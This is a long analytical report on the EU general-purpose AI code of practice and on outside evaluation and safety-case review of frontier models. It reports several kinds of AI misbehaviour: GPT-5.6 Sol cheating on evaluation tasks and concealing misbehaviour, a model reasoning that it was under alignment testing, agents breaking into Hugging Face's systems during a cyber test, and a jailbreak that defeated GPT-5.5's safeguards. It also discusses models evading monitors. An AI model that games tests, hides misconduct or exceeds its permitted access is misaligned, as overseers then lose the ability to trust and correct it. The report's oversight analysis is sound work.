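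Civil society organisations protested against the third draft in an open letter, and eight current and former members of the European Parliament expressed "great concern". The final text partly reverses the change they objected to. It requires every company to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not on this list, but a company must also look for other systemic risks of its own model, including risks to fundamental rights. Van der Geest's objection to the third draft, that developers would decide for themselves which risks were foreseeable, still partly applies to this version.

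The other provision concerned outside evaluators. The first draft called for independent expert testing before a company deployed an advanced model. The third draft would have required companies to have independent outside evaluators assess systemic risk before release, including by testing the model, unless the companies could deem the model sufficiently safe. The final text still requires outside evaluators but describes their task as testing the model. It makes exceptions for a model similar to one already shown to be safe, and for a company that searches early and still can't find qualified evaluators.

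The final duty looks narrower, because someone who tests a model may only report what it did, while someone who assesses risk can question the company's whole argument. A non-profit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry had pushed back against outside evaluation, though far less than against the copyright rules. This doesn't show that the pressure had any effect. Few qualified evaluators were available in 2025, so the chairs may simply have doubted that every company could find one in time.

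Some participants, including BEUC, published their own comments. The Commission doesn't appear to have published the full set or a record of how each comment was handled. The AI Office received 354 submissions and could hardly have answered every sentence, but it could have explained the 20 or so most disputed changes in a few pages.

### Copyright and the complaint of overreach

Authors and publishers fought over the copyright chapter, which changed between drafts. An early draft would have required companies to carry out "copyright due diligence" on datasets they obtained from others. The third draft required only reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information about such datasets. UGGC Avocats' list of the final copyright measures doesn't mention third-party datasets. EPRS (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, counts five copyright measures among the 40 in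 the finished code, including one on respecting publishers' refusals when crawling the web.

Google and Microsoft had argued that the earlier copyright measures would reverse the burden of proof. Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, complained that companies had used authors' works without asking and that authors now had to prove it. Authors often can't do so because developers don't publish the titles they trained on. The council also wrote to the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, calling the procedure "rushed" and inappropriate.

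CAIDP, a non-profit that belonged to three working groups, thought the third draft had moved further from the Act's aims on transparency and fundamental rights. Reporters Without Borders left the process. Others stayed because they feared the text would become even weaker without them, though one admitted that staying helped to legitimise it. Leaving probably has more effect early, when the organiser still needs a broad list of participants, than after the third draft.

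The companies made the opposite complaint. In January 2025, Google told the Commission that other participants heavily outweighed model developers. Google was right about the headcount, but it mattered little because the working groups did not decide by vote. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, and Google and Microsoft said the requirements went beyond the AI Act. The US government's mission to the EU also sent a letter objecting to the code.

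The claim about the Act deserves more attention than the general complaints about innovation. A code that only helps companies follow a law shouldn't add duties to it, and a commenter can check whether it does by comparing the two texts clause by clause. Virkkunen gave the companies a political answer, promising that the code would not create "any extra burden".

More than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the EU to postpone its AI rules for two years, according to Courthouse News. The Commission went ahead with the code.

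IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that industry groups still found the final code too restrictive, while safety advocates and civil society found it too deferential to the companies. Both sides could be correct about different measures, so their opposing criticisms don't show that the chairs got the balance right.

At least one later challenge to the code relies on the companies' own test. The Act requires developers to document how much energy they used to build a model. Bertuzzi's *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application* (2025) describes a complaint by Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, that the code unlawfully excuses companies that lack the data. Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026) dates the resulting inquiry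 to 19 February 2026. The Ombudswoman can question the Commission and make recommendations, but she can't remove a clause from the code.

### Who signed

Kroet (2025) reported 26 signatories on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties applied. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI were among them. Mistral signed too, despite having asked for a delay. Meta had announced on 18 July that it would not sign. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

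The European Commission and the AI Board confirmed that the code was adequate. By April 2026 the list of signatories had grown to 28, but a September 2026 copy of the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists only 21, with eight names removed and one added. The missing signatories, such as Lawise and Cyber Institute, are not well-known model developers, and the Commission gives no reason for their removal. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI remain on the list. Apple, which the organisers had invited to the developers' workshops, is absent, as are the large Chinese developers.

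Most of the leading Western developers therefore accepted the code, which had been uncertain while Google and Meta were threatening to stay out. This mattered to the chairs because a code without signatories would have had little practical use. One civil society representative had predicted during the drafting that the companies would get just enough concessions to make them sign. The list of signatories fits that prediction, but it also fits the simpler explanation that signing was easier than proving compliance alone.

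The signatories now meet in a taskforce chaired by the AI Office to help them apply the code consistently. Companies therefore still have a regular forum for discussing with the regulator what the measures mean. Outside groups have the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which is more general. At its second meeting, on 16 November 2026, the Advisory Forum elected one co-chair for non-commercial interests and one for commercial interests, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

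### Later EU consultations

The Commission used much the same method for its next code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content. Six independent experts drafted it with input from more than 180 stakeholders, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes transparency on AI content with landmark labelling Code*. The experts published their first draft in December 2025, and participants had 37 days, until 23 January 2026, to comment on it. That was more than twice the time allowed for the first draft of the earlier code, although the comment period again included Christmas. The final text came out in June 2026, which gave companies at least a month before the duties applied on 2 August.

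The text again became less demanding between the first draft and the last. National Law Review's *AI-Generated Content in the European Union* lists several measures that were mandatory in the draft but optional in the final code, such as a function for adding visible labels. The final code also requires only one layer of marking in some cases where the draft required several.

The later code gives the reason for one of its changes. The experts made forensic detection, which identifies AI content from traces in the content instead of from a label, optional because the methods weren't yet good enough to meet the Act's quality requirements. A critic can dispute that reason with test results. The earlier code gives no such explanation for the change to discrimination. But the later code doesn't seem to have come with a full record of how comments were handled either.

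The Commission's consultation on fundamental rights offers more time to comment and a chance to test the draft. In November 2026 the Commission published a draft template for the assessment that some users of high-risk AI systems must carry out before deployment. Anyone could comment until 15 January 2027, which allowed at least 52 days. The AI Office also invited organisations to volunteer by 4 December to try the template, just under a year before the duty applies. The comparison slightly favours this consultation because the template covers a simpler subject than frontier models. Still, developers could have tried the earlier code's reporting forms on an existing model while the chairs were revising the text.

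## Outside experts testing a model before its release

The EU code usually requires signatories to have outside evaluators test their most advanced models before release. Each company still picks the evaluators and largely decides what they can see, and most such testing outside the EU is voluntary. Evaluators therefore have to negotiate their working conditions, and a careful reader can often tell from the published report how good those conditions were.

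| Step | What the two sides have to settle | Warning sign in the published report |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Who does the work, who pays, and what other business they have together | Mentions "external testers" but no names |
| Contract | What is confidential, and who must approve publication | No statement of who approved the text |
| Version | Early or final model, safeguards on or off, access to the model's reasoning | Only a product name, with no version |
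| Computing budget | How much computing power and which supporting software | A single score with no budget beside it |
| Time | Number of days with the final version | No dates |
| Publication | When the report appears and what the developer may remove | Conclusions without evidence, and no mention of redactions |
| Findings | Who must respond, and by when | Problems listed, but no changes or repeat tests |

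### Choosing and paying the evaluators

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of external testing. Evaluators test a model with their own methods, evaluators review OpenAI's methods, and specialists try the model on tasks from their own field. Evaluators who use their own methods are the most likely to find a problem that the developer never looked for.

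Reviewing a test's methods can be better than repeating the test when it is very expensive. Before releasing gpt-oss, an open model, OpenAI retrained it to estimate how dangerous a hostile user could make it. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat that work, so OpenAI asked outside experts to criticise its methods and results.

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for large developers, gives similar reasons for using outside experts: they can confirm a company's claims, add independent methods and supply missing expertise. Its members use them "where appropriate", so each company decides when to do so.

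OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the results. METR, a non-profit that tests what frontier models can do on their own, refuses payment but accepts free access, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Refusing money removes only part of the pressure on an evaluator, which still needs the developer's goodwill to get access to the next model. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes this as a "lopsided power dynamic".

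OpenAI's announcements about GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026, are an example of a developer crediting outside testers only vaguely. *Safety overview* (2026), published that day, cites "internal and external jailbreak testing" as part of the evidence for OpenAI's claim that Astra is harder to misuse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. (A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards.) It doesn't name the outside testers or say how long they had. *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days earlier, is equally vague. OpenAI refers readers to the system card for details, but readers can't tell from the announcements alone which findings came from outsiders and which came from OpenAI's own staff.

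### What the contract covers

Evaluators normally sign a non-disclosure agreement before they see anything. OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts, which is unusual. Under these terms, confidential information includes unreleased models, their outputs, the evaluator's own work and the contract. The evaluator must get OpenAI's written approval before publishing.

In one of the excerpts, most confidentiality duties end after two years, although trade secrets stay protected. Evaluators may also publish results from a version that OpenAI has released to the public. An evaluator whose report OpenAI blocks could therefore repeat the tests on the public model and publish those results. This wouldn't help if the problem appeared only in an unreleased version, such as an early one or one without safeguards.

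OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so individual contracts may differ. Before signing, an evaluator should at least secure the right to disclose that it tested the model, under what conditions it did so, and whether the developer removed anything from its report. It should also ask for a deadline for the developer's review, since a company can delay an awkward report without rejecting it.

### Which version, with which safeguards

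Testing an early version gives evaluators more time, but developers keep training the model, so the final version may behave differently. OpenAI gave testers both early versions and the final candidates of o3, which was released in April 2025, according to its answers to a Future of Life Institute survey (2025).

Evaluators who want to know what a model can do need a version with few safeguards. If a model refuses to answer a question about a dangerous virus, they can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. To test the safeguards, they need the version customers will use. OpenAI says it has given both kinds to outside testers in biology and cybersecurity.

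METR (2026) reports that OpenAI gave it the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol to evaluate, a version without the usual guardrails, and the model's raw "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI also supplied a guide to its own testing software and answers to a questionnaire about risk. Outside evaluators usually get less access than this, and access varies between companies. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether several models would sabotage safety research, it could read the full reasoning of Anthropic's models, including an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5, but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5.

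Reading a model's reasoning can change how outside testers interpret a result. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if it believed that a high score might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its reasoning contained clear signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in a control condition. Without access to the reasoning, Apollo could have reported only that the model answered correctly. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes both findings.

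Access to a model's written reasoning may be becoming less useful to evaluators. OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Evaluators of later models will probably also need other evidence, such as records of what a model did during training.

The UK institute's experts, for example, tested GPT-5.5's safeguards and found a single approach that got past them across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's own tests could easily have missed this serious weakness if its staff had tried only simpler attacks.

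Testing with weak safeguards creates its own risks. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside partners had found model activity beyond the intended limits of their cyber tests. An evaluator should check that its test environment is properly isolated before asking for a less restricted model.

### Computing budget and scoring

A model often does better on a task with more computing power, which evaluators usually measure in tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes. In one of the UK institute's cyber tests, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe such a score as a lower bound on what the model can do.

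OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success. Even if a model completes an attack in only 5% of attempts, an attacker paying $50 per attempt would spend about $1,000 on average for each success.

The supporting software also matters, because it gives the model tools and helps it keep track of a long task. OpenAI asks evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least one test with Codex, its coding software. Developers shouldn't normally choose an evaluator's methods, but this request seems reasonable because better software tends to reveal more of a model's abilities.

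METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on scoring. METR measures a model's "time horizon", meaning how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated often, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup.

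| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other test scores that OpenAI had shared, it still concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of other leading systems and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI that improves itself. The conclusion may well be right, but it is less independent than it looks because part of the evidence came from the company under review, as METR, to its credit, made clear.

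Even a well-funded test covers a limited set of situations. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to know whether results hold outside a test's specific settings. Stanford's Anka Reuel added that tests become less reliable when evaluators move from one model to several agents working together.

### How many days the evaluators have

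In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. OpenAI's survey answer about o3 that July only partly addresses this report, because early versions let evaluators start sooner but don't give them more time with the model that customers will use.

Under the EU code's safety chapter, signatories should give evaluators adequate time, with 20 working days as a rough guide for most tests. An exception covers companies that search early but can't find a qualified evaluator. The code's example of an early search is a public call open for 20 working days.

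In an invented example, evaluators have 20 days. They spend 3 on set-up and 4 on writing and clearance, which leaves 13 for tests. The final version of the model arrives at the start of day 12.

| Working days | Activity | Days of testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Set-up | 0 |
| 4 to 11 | Tests of an early version | 8 |
| 12 to 16 | Tests of the final version | 5 |
| 17 to 20 | Writing and clearance | 0 |

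The developer could truthfully announce four weeks of outside evaluation, even though the evaluators tested the final model for only five days. If they found a serious problem on day 16, they would have no time to test a fix. An evaluator should ask for a written delivery date for the final version and an extension if it arrives late. The evaluator should also decide early which tests to repeat on that version.

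METR's summary of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation describes the access it had but not how many days the evaluation took, so readers can't tell how much of the work METR had to rush. OpenAI calls the period before that model family's general release its "most extensive evaluation period yet", but this refers to human and automated testing as a whole and doesn't specify how long outside testers had.

Some things have improved since the 2025 report. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its protections. METR reported in October 2026 that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents and had found several new ones. METR had done a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic earlier that year. These longer projects examined systems inside the companies, so they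 don't show whether evaluators now have enough time with each new model before its release.

Developers have reasons to move quickly. A company that waits while its rivals release their models may lose customers without making the world much safer. Users also wait longer for improvements, which for Astra included tools to help defenders find and fix security flaws. And a model can do harm before release, because the company's own staff and systems already use it. These are good reasons not to add months of testing at the end, but they don't justify giving evaluators the final version too late to test it properly.

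### Clearing and publishing the report

OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's text on GPT-5.6 Sol. The two sides had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

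An evaluator can also reassure readers by listing what it left out. After METR published its report on GPT-5, Lucas Sato said in an online comment that METR had removed details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said none of this affected METR's conclusions. Readers can judge from such a list whether the missing material sounds important, though they can't verify his claim.

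The public usually sees the results too late to object to a release. METR's reports on GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5.5 are dated the day each model came out, and its report on GPT-4o came almost three months after the release. METR calls its work on GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.5 "predeployment" evaluation, but the term refers to when METR did the testing, not when it published the results.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the two usual reasons for not publishing everything, misuse and commercial sensitivity, and both are fair. Evaluators can also be attacked. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR itself considers it "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for accidental leaks.

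Readers often need secret information to judge the risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that this can lead to arguments and redactions (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). A fair contract would let the developer remove technical details but not conclusions, and would let the evaluator say when a removal weakened the report.

METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. This may have made the companies more willing to take part, but it limits the report's usefulness to customers and regulators, who would want those comparisons. METR called for clearer standards on what developers should disclose to assessors and the public.

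### Acting on the findings

Testing is most useful when it leads to a fix and then another test. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR that this cycle can inform the decision to release a model. An outside evaluator normally can't insist that the developer make the fix and test again.

OpenAI's handling of gpt-oss is a good example to follow. Outside assessors reviewed the company's methods for several weeks and recommended changes. OpenAI recorded which recommendations it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others. This record was in effect a disposition of comments, which NIST did not publish for its draft on the misuse of AI models.

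Most claims about the effect of outside testing are harder to check. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits CAISI and the UK institute with "concrete improvements" to its systems. The claim is plausible, especially given the UK institute's success against GPT-5.5's safeguards. It would be more convincing if OpenAI listed each problem, the fix and the result of a repeat test, and the list could omit details that would help an attacker.

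A developer may have little time to respond to an outside evaluation. METR shared its interim report on GPT-5 with OpenAI on 1 August 2025, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. Six days may be enough to adjust a filter or delay a launch, but probably not to retrain a large model and test it again. Evaluators can give developers some more time by reporting serious problems as soon as they find them.

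Some findings concern the company more than the model. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol cheat, and OpenAI told METR about incidents in which the model had concealed misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared these problems, because this suggested that the company would also notice worse ones. If a later model seemed better behaved, METR would worry that it had merely learned to avoid detection. METR concluded that testing before release can't determine whether this has happened without deep access to a company's internal systems.

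### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with access to staff, records and models in training. The case for embedding evaluators became much stronger after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, during a cybersecurity test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model.

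In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same in response on 12 September. Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. By 8 October, Anthropic's position appeared to have softened. The company told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new firms. This rule gives evaluators the least freedom to publish when they are new and readers know least about them. OpenAI said it wanted only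 to redact confidential information.

Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, is leading the work. Anthropic is paying for the evaluation, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is large enough that it may not depend on Anthropic financially, but it does not appear to meet the letter's standard.

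Anthropic's second choice is easier to defend. On 15 October, it announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. The company is also working with SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The table draws on the evaluators' announcements, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes OpenAI's and Apollo's public announcements at length.

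| Evaluator | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and its monitoring systems | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
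| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no payment from OpenAI |

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce, one of the evaluators, supports him on access, stating in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that what it has is not comparable to "employee-like" access. OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team and decides whether to grant requests for more material.

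The limits on publication may matter more. Transluce will work with at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. The main argument for embedding evaluators was that dangerous behaviour can appear before release, so this restriction keeps some of the most relevant findings from the public. Transluce will, however, give its complete report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can take disputes about access or redactions there.

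Apollo, by contrast, can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to an Apollo announcement quoted by Mowshowitz. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits as an essential part of the agreement.

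Evaluators also need a developer's employees to feel free to talk to them. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whatever the reason, some staff may now hesitate to talk to evaluators. OpenAI could help by publishing clear rules on what they may share.

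The companies' fear of leaks is understandable, since an embedded evaluator could learn secrets very valuable to a rival. Reuters reports that the negotiators discussed having company staff watch evaluators at work and barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second proposal seems fairer, because employees may say less to evaluators when a colleague is listening. An evaluator such as METR, which is working with both companies, could comply with the second by using separate teams.

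Transluce has set the best example so far of how to report on these arrangements. It will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. It will also describe its working conditions using AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard on minimum operating conditions. If every evaluator did this, readers could compare the access that different companies allow. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't yet agreed on the details.

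## Outside experts reviewing a developer's written safety argument

A developer can get correct test results and still be wrong to conclude that a model is safe to release. Suppose a developer gives a model 20 hacking tasks, sees it fail them all, and concludes that it couldn't help anyone break into a hospital's network. An outside evaluator might repeat the tasks. Someone reviewing the written argument would ask whether the tasks resemble a real attack on a hospital, whether attackers would give the model better tools than the testers did, and whether the conclusion will still hold after the next update.

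Reviewers of a safety argument look for missing steps, weak evidence and unstated assumptions. They can do much of this without using the model, but they need the documents behind the argument. If they have only a published summary, they often can't tell whether the developer skipped a step or left it out of the summary.

### Six reviewers and a Google DeepMind safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case about "scheming" by its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, meaning the covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model could cause severe harm this way only if it had both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. The company then argued from test results that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

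Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describe how six people reviewed this argument, each working about one day a week for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method from safety engineering in which reviewers trace every claim to its evidence and list "defeaters", the doubts that could overturn the conclusion. For some of them it was their first work on a safety case. They proceeded roughly in this order:

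1. They studied the method and the background to safety cases.
2. Each of them read DeepMind's case alone and wrote down initial doubts, so that they wouldn't influence one another.
3. They examined what the case covered, which decision it was supposed to support, and whether its logic held.
4. They drew up their own model of the system that the case was about.
5. They brainstormed ways in which the system could cause severe harm and worked out four of them in detail.
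6. In parallel, they weighed the test evidence, checked the cited literature and searched for counterexamples.
7. They wrote three "counter-cases", which are structured arguments that the safety case falls short. These challenged its reliance on tests, its reliance on human oversight, and its lack of evidence about the company's own procedures.

The reviewers found several basic gaps. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had published it as research, and they listed 14 possible purposes. The paper didn't define "severe harm", so the reviewers set their own threshold of $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The scope matters because a model that helps maintain Android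 could do far more damage than one that only a research team uses.

The reviewers rated the test evidence as moderate support for the narrow claim that the model did not show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the more important claim that the model lacks this ability in real use. They gave the evidence on situational awareness the same two ratings.

They also doubt that behavioural tests could ever be enough on their own. According to Barrett and colleagues, engineers typically have to show a failure probability of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm. Showing this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about three billion independent trials without a failure.

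The reviewers' most concrete challenge was to DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. They cited a faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024, and a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012. This evidence is limited because both incidents were accidents, whereas DeepMind was writing about deliberate and hidden harm, and Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. But the CrowdStrike case shows that a single bad change can get past ordinary checks, and DeepMind had supported its premise with little more than an analogy to human employees.

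The reviewers had very little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before the project began and could comment on a draft of their paper near the end. Some of the gaps may therefore exist only in DeepMind's published paper. For example, the company may have a detailed record of hazards that the reviewers never saw. The reviewers also judged the case by the standard for a release decision, which is strict for something that may have been meant as research. They acknowledge that the shortcomings reflect the state of the field more than a failing unique to DeepMind, and they praise the company for publishing an argument that outsiders could examine.

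Many of the problems were evident on first reading, especially to team members with more experience of AI and safety work. If DeepMind had been available to answer questions, the team could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material. Instead, the team spent weeks trying to reconstruct it. An organiser with little time should probably have experienced people read the case briefly first, then send the developer a list of questions.

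The review took three months, which is a long time for a company waiting to release a model, but the six reviewers worked only one day in five. Working full time, they could have finished in about three weeks, less than the 20 working days that the EU code suggests for most outside tests. Those three weeks would cover only one round of review, without time for the developer to reply and the reviewers to respond.

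Barrett and colleagues advise reviewers to set out to prove that the system is unsafe, because its developers will tend to look for reasons to believe the opposite. Reviewers should also form their own view of the risks before reading the developer's. Developers, for their part, should state:

- the decision that the case supports, and the exact version of the system it covers
- who will use the system, with which tools and under what oversight
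- which parts of the argument are weakest
- what evidence would overturn the conclusion
- which changes to the model or its use would make the case invalid.

Barrett and colleagues say a developer that has to withhold evidence should disclose that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers. They also want the safety case to name the company as its author, partly because people find it uncomfortable to give and receive criticism of an individual's work.

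### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR had much more help from the developer when it reviewed Anthropic's reports on "sabotage risk", the company's term for the risk that a model, acting on its own, contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. The first report, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues' *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), appeared in October 2025. Anthropic described it as practice for possible future obligations and released it with an internal review and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

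| Anthropic's document | Models covered | METR's review published | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage risk report | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 28 October 2025 | Agreed with the conclusion |
| Sabotage risk report | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 March 2026 | Agreed, but found several supporting claims weak |
| Section on automated research in the February 2026 Risk Report | Opus 4.6 and less capable models | 8 May 2026 | Agreed because of other evidence, but found the report's own evidence inadequate |

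The models were already in public use when each of METR's reviews appeared, so the reviews could influence Anthropic's later decisions but not the releases themselves. METR (2026) reported that its confidence about Opus 4.6 rested partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident, evidence that a reviewer working before the release would not have had.

The second review is the best documented. Anthropic published its report on Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, and METR's official review began the next day. METR asked more than two dozen questions in a shared Slack channel and in comments on the document. It sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February and received a revised report on 3 March. It published its review 29 days after starting.

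Anthropic withheld five passages from the public version of its sabotage risk report, citing intellectual property for four and public safety for one. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) concludes that publishing the passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat and added little to the public's understanding of the risk, though METR thought part of one passage could be made public. METR also found that one of the four passages withheld as intellectual property contained only commercially sensitive information. Readers can't check these judgements, but they know that someone outside the company has read the missing text.

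METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published the answers it gave in private, and some of those answers mattered. In one, Anthropic told METR that one of its capability tests had methodological problems and had probably overstated what the model could do. This made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected problems.

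METR assessed 15 of Anthropic's claims separately. It agreed with nine, mostly agreed with five and was uncertain about one, but it found significant issues with the reasoning behind eight of the 15. It had two main disagreements with Anthropic. METR thought the tests of the model's behaviour might be unreliable because the model could recognise that it was being tested, and it found very little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do on its own.

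For that limit, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. According to its report, none of them believed that the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. But METR found in the model's system card that three had originally called this likely and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. Without a fuller account, METR couldn't tell whether the follow-up had cleared up a misunderstanding or put pressure on people who had given an unwelcome answer. Argument review can catch problems like this one, which no test of the model would have revealed.

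Anthropic revised the report after seeing METR's questions and draft, and the changes led METR to drop two significant issues and six minor ones. The two significant issues were that Anthropic had considered only one stage of training as a likely source of dangerous goals, and that it hadn't stated clearly which abilities a model would need for sabotage. Six of the eight significant issues remained, and METR's list of dropped issues doesn't include its objections to the staff survey or to the reliability of the behavioural tests. METR published its reviews of both versions, so readers can follow objections through the exchange much as they could with a disposition of comments.

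METR (2026) was much more critical in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR again found a staff survey too small and its questions too coarse to support much of a conclusion, and it found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked that AI might greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it.

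METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the report. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of the model and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make but still found the report's support for the conclusion inadequate. It also noted that the conclusion did not extend to Claude Mythos Preview, which by May was Anthropic's most capable model.

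### What Anthropic's policy requires

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk. Under version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It must obtain an outside review only if a report meets both of these conditions:

- It covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or whose use in AI research has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress.
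- It is "significantly redacted", meaning that readers of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions.

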